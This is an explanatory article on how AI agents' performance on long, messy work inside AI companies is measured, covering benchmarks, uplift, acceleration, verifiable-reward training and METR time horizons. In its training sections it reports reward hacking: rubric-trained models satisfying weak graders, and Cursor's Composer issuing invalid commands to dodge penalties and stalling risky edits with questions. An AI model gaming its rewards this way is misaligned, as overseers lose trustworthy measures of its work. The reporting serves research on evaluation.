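# Measuring how well AI companies' internal systems do long and messy work

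## What is measured, and why use inside AI companies matters

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, use their own AI systems for a growing part of their work, including programming, data analysis, experiments and maintaining the computers used to train new models. Some of these tasks would take a skilled person days, and some come without a clear description of a good result. The companies and outside groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, try to measure how well the systems do this work. Forecasters use the results to judge how fast AI is improving, and companies and governments use them in decisions about safety.

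### Agents and benchmarks

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A coding agent, for example, reads some files, changes one, runs the program, looks at the error and tries again. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Until about then, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company used chatbots to write short snippets of code, which they copied into their editors by hand. By mid-2026, Anthropic's agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents.

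The usual test of a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for software, gives the model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Within two years, scores rose from the low single digits to saturation, where the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation often happens below 100% because some of the questions are faulty. On CORE-Bench, in which a model reruns the code and data behind a published paper to try to reproduce the results, scores went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

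It's hard to infer from such scores what happens in a workplace. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely leave out other parts of research, such as generating and ranking ideas. They add that nobody knows how directly higher scores translate into higher productivity amid the frictions of a real organisation. Anthropic similarly concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies.

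### Long tasks and messy tasks

A long task is one coherent piece of work that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Its length is measured by the person's time, even if the agent finishes in minutes. METR hires programmers and times them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one of METR's tasks, which is to write custom code for graphics chips that speeds up a tool for testing trades against past data, while keeping everything the tool already does. Programmers need about eight hours for it.

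The word "coherent" matters because the same amount of work can be one long task or many short ones. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is roughly 1,000 working days, or a little over one day per fix. The estimate doesn't show how much each fix relied on the others, so we can't tell from it whether Claude did one four-year task or 800 one-day tasks.

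The trading-tool task is long but well specified, because its goal is fully stated and a fixed procedure can check the result. A messy task has features such as unclear goals, missing information, serious consequences for mistakes, the involvement of other people, or slow feedback. A task can have some or all of these features, so messiness is a matter of degree.

Suppose a program's export button has stopped working, and a test in the codebase fails as a result. The agent has to make that test pass without breaking the others. It can check its work in seconds and try twenty times, and a wrong attempt has almost no consequences. Any two graders would agree on whether it succeeded.

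Suppose a new model scores worse than its developers expected, and a researcher has to choose the next experiment and carry it out over two weeks. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas and prioritising them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The first step is already difficult, because nobody supplies a list of candidate experiments. The researcher has to guess which explanation is likeliest, find out what colleagues have already tried, and secure time on the company's computers. Large training runs then need monitoring, which Chan and colleagues say relies on rules of thumb and fixes made on the fly. At the end, somebody has to judge whether the result is real. A bad choice of experiment may not become apparent until the two weeks are over, and even then no one knows what the other experiments would have found.

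Anthropic describes the same range as a career ladder. New staff get specific tasks, such as fixing an export button. More experienced staff get a goal, such as dealing with a network that slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what is worth working on. Anthropic says Claude already matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them at choosing goals.

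Long tasks are often messy, but there are enough exceptions to make a large difference to measurements of how long a task AI can do. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the length of task at which agents succeed half the time is around 20 times greater on a class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's test suite. The author had expected a gap of about four times. The author also thinks the length is shorter on randomly selected tasks from inside AI companies than on METR's suite. These are one researcher's rough estimates, and the post allows that the 20 could be well over 100. Still, if they are anywhere near right, it makes little sense to ask how long a task AI can do without saying what kind of task.

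### Why measure inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system by staff at the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers only systems available exclusively within the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that condition because it would leave out models that do sensitive work inside the company while customers use them too. They instead count models that carry out "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They seem to be right to reject exclusivity, at least for measurement, because releasing a model to customers does not stop staff from using it for research.

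One reason to measure use inside AI companies is that the strongest models are used there first. For example, Anthropic's staff widely used the company's Mythos Preview model during the later stages of its development. An evaluator who tests only models on sale may be testing the previous generation.

Staff also use the models under conditions that outsiders can't easily reproduce. An employee has a real problem to solve and access to the company's code and records, while an outside tester typically has to invent a task, pay for the computing, and start the agent with no knowledge of any particular organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that an external chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, while an internal research system might do both. Companies also often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which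 comply with any request. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the companies' advantage over the public in computing budget at something like 10,000 times. That is a round number from a social media post and not a measurement, but it seems hard to dispute that the companies have the larger budget.

One incident at Anthropic shows what these conditions add. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days. An outside tester could hardly have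 set this task, since it needs a live cluster with a real fault. Because Anthropic picked the example, it is evidence that such things happen but little evidence of how often.

Outside evaluators have begun to get more access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But even in its eleven-week study of Anthropic that autumn, METR relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

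The remaining reason is that how well an agent performs inside an AI company can affect the pace of AI progress, while its performance elsewhere mostly does not. A better agent helps an accounting firm get more accounting done, but it can also help an AI company build the next agent sooner. Chan and colleagues use the term AI R&D automation for the use of AI to carry out parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. They describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that goes into AI development, the improvements lead to a more capable system, and that system finds further improvements.

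Some of this is already happening. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase. The strength of the loop is much less clear. Chan and colleagues say that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

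### Internal availability and public release

The lead that AI companies' staff have over the public in access to new models has varied a lot. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage of training) about seven months before releasing it, and kept its o1 model secret for ten months. The same post argues that the gap has since narrowed because competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. That was a reasonable reading of the trend, but events in 2026 have complicated it. Anthropic's charts list Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release, and in the autumn METR received benchmark scores for Anthropic models that the public could not use.

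The delay between internal use and public release matters for measuring the speed of progress, because the measurement depends on each model's date as well as its score. Suppose two successive models reach a company's staff twelve months apart. The company releases the older one a month after staff get it, and the newer one after five months of extra testing. The public releases are therefore sixteen months apart, which makes progress look a quarter slower than it was.

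Because unreleased models have no release date, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dates them by the day on which most Anthropic employees could use them. This is about the closest thing to a launch inside a company. It is also roughly when a model can start to help at scale with the work on its successor, which the end of training would not capture. However, a chart that used staff-access dates for the newest models and release dates for all the older ones would somewhat overstate the recent speed of progress.

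Including unreleased internal models raises the estimated speed of improvement from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but that explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about AI inside AI companies tend to conflate what an agent can do alone, how much it speeds people up, and how fast the companies' models are improving.

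- **What can an agent do alone?** Researchers estimate this from the length and messiness of the tasks it completes, from experts' grades on work that has no answer key, and from its success rate on the real work that staff hand to it.
- **How much does it speed people up?** The name for this is uplift: how many times faster people complete their own work with AI than without it. The evidence comes from staff surveys and from experiments that compare people working with and without AI.
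- **How fast are the models improving?** Acceleration is how many times faster a company's models are improving than they did in an earlier reference period. Evaluators estimate it mainly from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and compare its recent growth with its earlier growth.

Company-wide figures, such as the split of spending between computing and salaries, help show how far AI has taken over the work in practice, but they don't directly answer any of the three questions.

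Estimates of speedup can differ widely at the same company in the same month. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the acceleration of the company's models at about two times, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But even an exact 12 would be compatible with METR's figure, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

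Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives the arithmetic. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at one half and *s* at 12, the result is about 1.85. The one half is only an illustration, and real research does not divide neatly into sequential parts, but the example shows how a very large speedup on individual tasks can become a modest one for the company.

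Uplift needs careful interpretation because "four times faster" can mean several things. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out one straightforward reading, that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. But someone who writes four times as much code might honestly give the same answer to the poll.

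Acceleration can happen without AI, for example when a company hires more researchers or buys more computers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. So a faster trend alone isn't enough to tell how much the agents contributed.

An agent's ability to work alone also doesn't determine how useful it is. An agent that can finish a task may save little time if a person then has to check everything it did, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Conversely, an agent that is far from replacing a researcher may still help many researchers produce the next model much sooner, and this case has caused more trouble in practice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assessed the dangers of automated research using internal research tests,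 monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

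## Why tasks that are hard to train on are more informative

AI companies train their models on many tasks that a program can grade, and most benchmarks consist of the same kind of task. So a high score may mostly reflect practice on similar problems, and may be a poor guide to how well the model does work that no program can grade.

### How training on verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In training on verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides the reward. For the broken export button, the steps are roughly these:

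1. The company gives the model a codebase that contains the bug and asks for a fix.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, say eight. Chance plays a part in what a language model writes, so the attempts differ.
3. A program runs the test suite on each result.
4. Attempts that pass get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely.

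The company repeats this over thousands of tasks. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. An attempt with reward *r* enters the update with the weight

(*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore needs a check that takes few resources to run and plenty of tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds.

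### Kwa's argument

METR's time horizon research estimates how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote that research, points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. An automatically graded test needs a task, a setting and a check, which are the same three things a company needs for training, and companies already train their models extensively this way. For such a test not to overstate real-world performance at all, its designers would essentially have to build more realistic settings than the companies do, which Kwa says is hard.

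A company can end up training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without cheating. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. Even if a benchmark keeps its test questions secret, a company may train on published practice questions that look very similar. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, said on its podcast that a company might happen to buy a training environment that resembles someone's hidden benchmark.

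Suppose two models each solve 70 of the 100 bug-fixing tasks in a public benchmark. Model A's developers trained it on a broad range of software work, while Model B's developers bought 5,000 practice tasks that closely copy the benchmark's, with the same libraries and kinds of bug. On 100 bugs from a company's own backlog, A fixes 60 and B fixes 35, a difference that didn't show up in their benchmark scores. The benchmark would have been a better test if developers couldn't have bought thousands of close copies of its tasks.

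Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much better. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a new model is equally likely to resemble A or B. If models like A pass the benchmark 90% of the time and models like B pass it 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the new model resembles A from 50% to only 60%. On a task that is hard to train on, with pass rates of 50% and 5%, a pass raises it to 91%. With these invented numbers, however, a failure is more informative on the benchmark, where it lowers the probability to 20%, than on the harder task, where it lowers it to 34%, because even models like A fail the harder task half the time.

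### What makes a task hard to train on

The two-week experiment described earlier has most of the features that make training difficult. Feedback comes late. A test suite can return a result in a minute, but a model repeating the experiment back to back would get 26 results a year. A company can run attempts in parallel, though each would occupy computers for two weeks. Each result is also a single number for thousands of actions, so it is hard to work out which of them to encourage.

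There are also few examples to train on. In an experiment described below, a small model made most of its gains in mathematics and code from only 1,000 training questions. But even 1,000 two-week projects would take one person about 40 years. With fewer examples, the model may learn the quirks of particular projects instead of the skill they have in common.

Many tasks also have no automatic check. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives the example of documentation, which is mostly free prose, so it is hard to test its quality automatically. People can judge it instead, but training uses judgments much faster than people can make them. One training run in the same small-model experiment used about 61,000 attempts in roughly three hours. An expert who spent ten minutes judging each one would need about five working years.

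Unstated goals distort the training signal even where a check exists, because the check covers only part of what people want. A proposed change to a program can pass the tests and still be one that the project's maintainers would reject, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports. Rewarding a model for passing the tests doesn't train it to meet the goals they leave out.

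Tasks that depend on context are hard to train on because a realistic exercise has to include the company's code, history and people. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. They say the hardest part of building realistic exercises is modelling the user, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. If the simulated user is unrealistic, the model is rewarded for behaviour that real users may not want.

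These obstacles also make evaluation harder. If nobody can cheaply mark a task 61,000 times for training, marking it 100 times for a test is usually slow and expensive, and the marks may be unreliable. Tasks that are hard to train on are more informative only if someone can still judge the results reasonably well.

### How a company could target a published test

METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, so it's a natural place to look for signs that companies target a benchmark in training. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. Most of these were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. The HCAST paper, which covers most of METR's tasks, describes the topic of each in an appendix.

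A company that wanted a better result could generate practice tasks on those topics, or pay a data vendor to write them, and train on them. It wouldn't need the test tasks themselves. With 14 tasks in the range, one extra success adds seven percentage points to the success rate there. According to the post, one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the estimated time horizon.

The post does not accuse any company of doing this on purpose. Companies have their own reasons to train on these topics, and OpenAI has said that it targets such abilities in its Codex coding models. But the chart is still a concern, because its tasks then measure what the companies are working hardest on. Training choices can also lower a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. There were only six of the longer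 tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because it is dangerous. If so, the model's result partly reflected a safety decision.

METR staff disputed some of the post's statistical points in the comments, but someone who co-wrote METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks belonged near the top of a list of ways people overrate or misread time horizons.

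### Do skills carry over to work that no program can check?

Kwa's argument would matter much less if training on checkable tasks made models equally good at everything else. Some skill clearly does carry over. Burnham observes that coding agents are useful for many tasks that don't obviously resemble any benchmark, though he acknowledges that companies may be training on far more kinds of tasks than outsiders see.

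Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the carry-over directly in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and the same number of questions. They varied only the questions and the source of the reward, which was either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model, a second model that scores a whole reply by how much people would probably like it. The figures below for mathematics and code are percentages of problems solved. The figures for chat are percentages of comparisons in which a language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply.

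| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths questions, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths questions, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

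Training on checkable mathematics produced about 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval that training on chat did, and about 71% on Arena-Hard. Adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many, drawn from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on chat, without an answer key, transferred much better to mathematics and code. It produced almost all of the improvement there, except on the hardest competition problems, where it produced about 60%.

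The four trained models in the table differ in the same way as the invented A and B. Their mathematics scores are within about one point of each other, while their AlpacaEval scores range from 29.9 to 61.2. The difference remained on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and style, so longer or more heavily formatted replies don't explain it.

These results may not hold for work inside AI companies, because the models were tiny by current standards and the uncheckable tasks were single chat replies, with no tools, colleagues or two-week delays. Still, they suggest that some, but not all, of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones.

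### Training with rubrics and model graders

Companies can also make uncheckable tasks trainable. A popular method in 2026 is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and have another language model decide whether an answer meets each one. If *g* is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the criterion's weight, the reward is

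Σ*wg* / Σ*w*.

The model can then train on medical advice or scientific explanations much as it would on bug fixes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

A model trained against a grader learns to satisfy that grader, even where the grader is wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to mark as met and measured the share that three stronger models all judged unmet. With a weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, or was merely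 on the right topic.

A stronger grader cut the share to between 15% and 28% and kept it from rising. But when Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare answers without the rubrics, these judges preferred the original model to the trained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Better graders therefore fixed much of the grading problem but did not correct for what the rubrics omit.

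Researchers are working on both problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some criteria at every training step, so the model never trains twice on the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

Limited evidence suggests that training with rubrics improves performance on other tasks. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports better instruction following and reasoning that carries over to other domains. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on a few hundred prompts did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction in a different test, but the small overall gain could be due to chance (p = 0.28). *QUBRIC* also found that vague questions lead to vague rubrics, whose rewards carry little information. Attempts to make a question more specific could introduce a guideline or document that doesn't exist, and the rubric then mainly tested whether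 the model refused to answer. This suggests that rubrics will make tasks with unclear goals trainable much later than tasks where experts can write down what a good answer contains.

### Training on real work

A company can also train on real users' projects instead of imitating a workplace. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users, turns their reactions into rewards, and can release an improved version in about five hours. The gains over the previous version were modest in one comparison. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

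Composer found loopholes here too. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Staff noticed and changed the rewards. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

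AI companies can collect similar material from their own staff. The Information reported in *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* that some AI researchers were recording meetings and computer work so that future models could learn from the recordings. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to capture keystrokes, clicks and some screenshots. Meta paused the programme in June after the data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026).

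Recordings of people working supply the examples and context that messy tasks otherwise lack as training material. They help less with judging how good the work was. A recording shows which experiment a researcher chose, but not whether a different one would have been better. A model that only imitates the choice will also copy the researcher's mistakes.

The set of tasks that are hard to train on is therefore shrinking, and better models may shrink it further by acting as better graders. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that a task may look unverifiable today partly because current models are limited. Evaluators can't rely on the same set of hard-to-train-on tasks for years.

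### Other explanations for the gap, and scores that are too low

Training may not be the only reason agents do so well on checkable tasks. A check also helps them while they work. In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, who works on MirrorCode at Epoch AI, says agents can keep going for a very long time because the task is precise enough for them to know how much progress they have made. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about massive software tasks suggested another reason, that such projects are easy to split up and delegate.

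It's hard to separate these causes with existing data. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of agents working on METR's tasks to test several explanations for why agents are so much stronger on some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, though its author mostly blames the dataset and the method of analysis for this. If any of these explanations is right, scores on checkable tasks will overstate performance on messy work, but the remedy depends on which one it is. If agents struggle because they can't tell how well they are doing, more practice on checkable tasks may not help much.

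Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. An agent may fail because it can't get past a website's check for human users, which has little to do with the skill being tested. For AI companies, the limited budgets of these tests matter more than such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues mention an experiment in which Claude built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000. Few evaluators can pay that for each of a hundred tasks. On MirrorCode's hardest programs, of around 100,000 lines, the best agents failed even with hundreds of millions of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), but Adamczewski's best guess was that they would succeed with more. A company with a much larger computing budget could therefore get better results on precisely specified software than the benchmark suggests, even if the same model's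 score overstates how well it chooses experiments.

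## Time horizon: rating agents by how long tasks take people

METR calculates its time horizons from this kind of precisely specified software work. Time horizons are meant to put all agents on one scale. A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know the benchmark, and when a benchmark saturates, scores on its replacement can't be compared with the old ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results puts its chance of success at 50%.

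The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, rejects the common reading of the horizon as the length of time an agent can work unattended.

### From tasks to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks in three groups: 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data into another format, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. A program scores every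 task.

To get the human times, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The first version used over 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

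METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Staff try this setup on a small separate set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent gets six independent runs at every task in the main set, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, the agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

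The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which has the formula

success probability = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the predicted success rate is σ(0), or one half. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

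Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The formula can also be used to find the task length at which an agent has a given success rate. A success rate of 80% requires β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 48 minutes, about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. This is within the range that Kwa and colleagues found, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. That range corresponds to a β of between about 0.54 and 0.69.

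An employer might care more about the 99% horizon, which for this agent would be about 71 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A 50% success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it had put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So on most two-hour tasks the result would be the same every time, but a user can't tell from the horizon whether it would be success or failure.

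### How fast the horizon has grown

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In Kwa and colleagues' data, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the method.

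Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16, while GPT-4 did so in 8. The comparison is a bit unfair to o1, which failed on harder tasks because it had solved the easier ones.

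The seven-month doubling time is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, the figure METR's old tasks were giving by then. But the revised tasks lowered the estimate from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

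Part of this change came from the tasks. When METR re-estimated the same models on the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Raising the newest points and lowering the oldest makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall. That seems fair, but a doubling time depends on the set of tasks as well as on the models.

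These are some of the horizons on the revised suite. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
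| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but still concluded that the forecasts had been much too conservative.

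The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* took the January revision to show that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of spending on computing.

METR published its next major revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. The update also included research tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse than on coding.

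A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year, so the predicted slowdown had not shown up in METR's estimate. At that rate, an agent with a four-hour horizon would have a successor with a 40-hour horizon a year later, compared with about 13 hours at the old seven-month rate. This does not show that progress sped up between January and November, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

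### Running out of long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, the results show that its horizon is long but hardly constrain how long. The curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and the crossing point depends on a few tasks. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve. A sample that leaves out two or three hard tasks can produce a much longer horizon, which is why the top of Opus 4.6's interval is more than twelve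 times the bottom.

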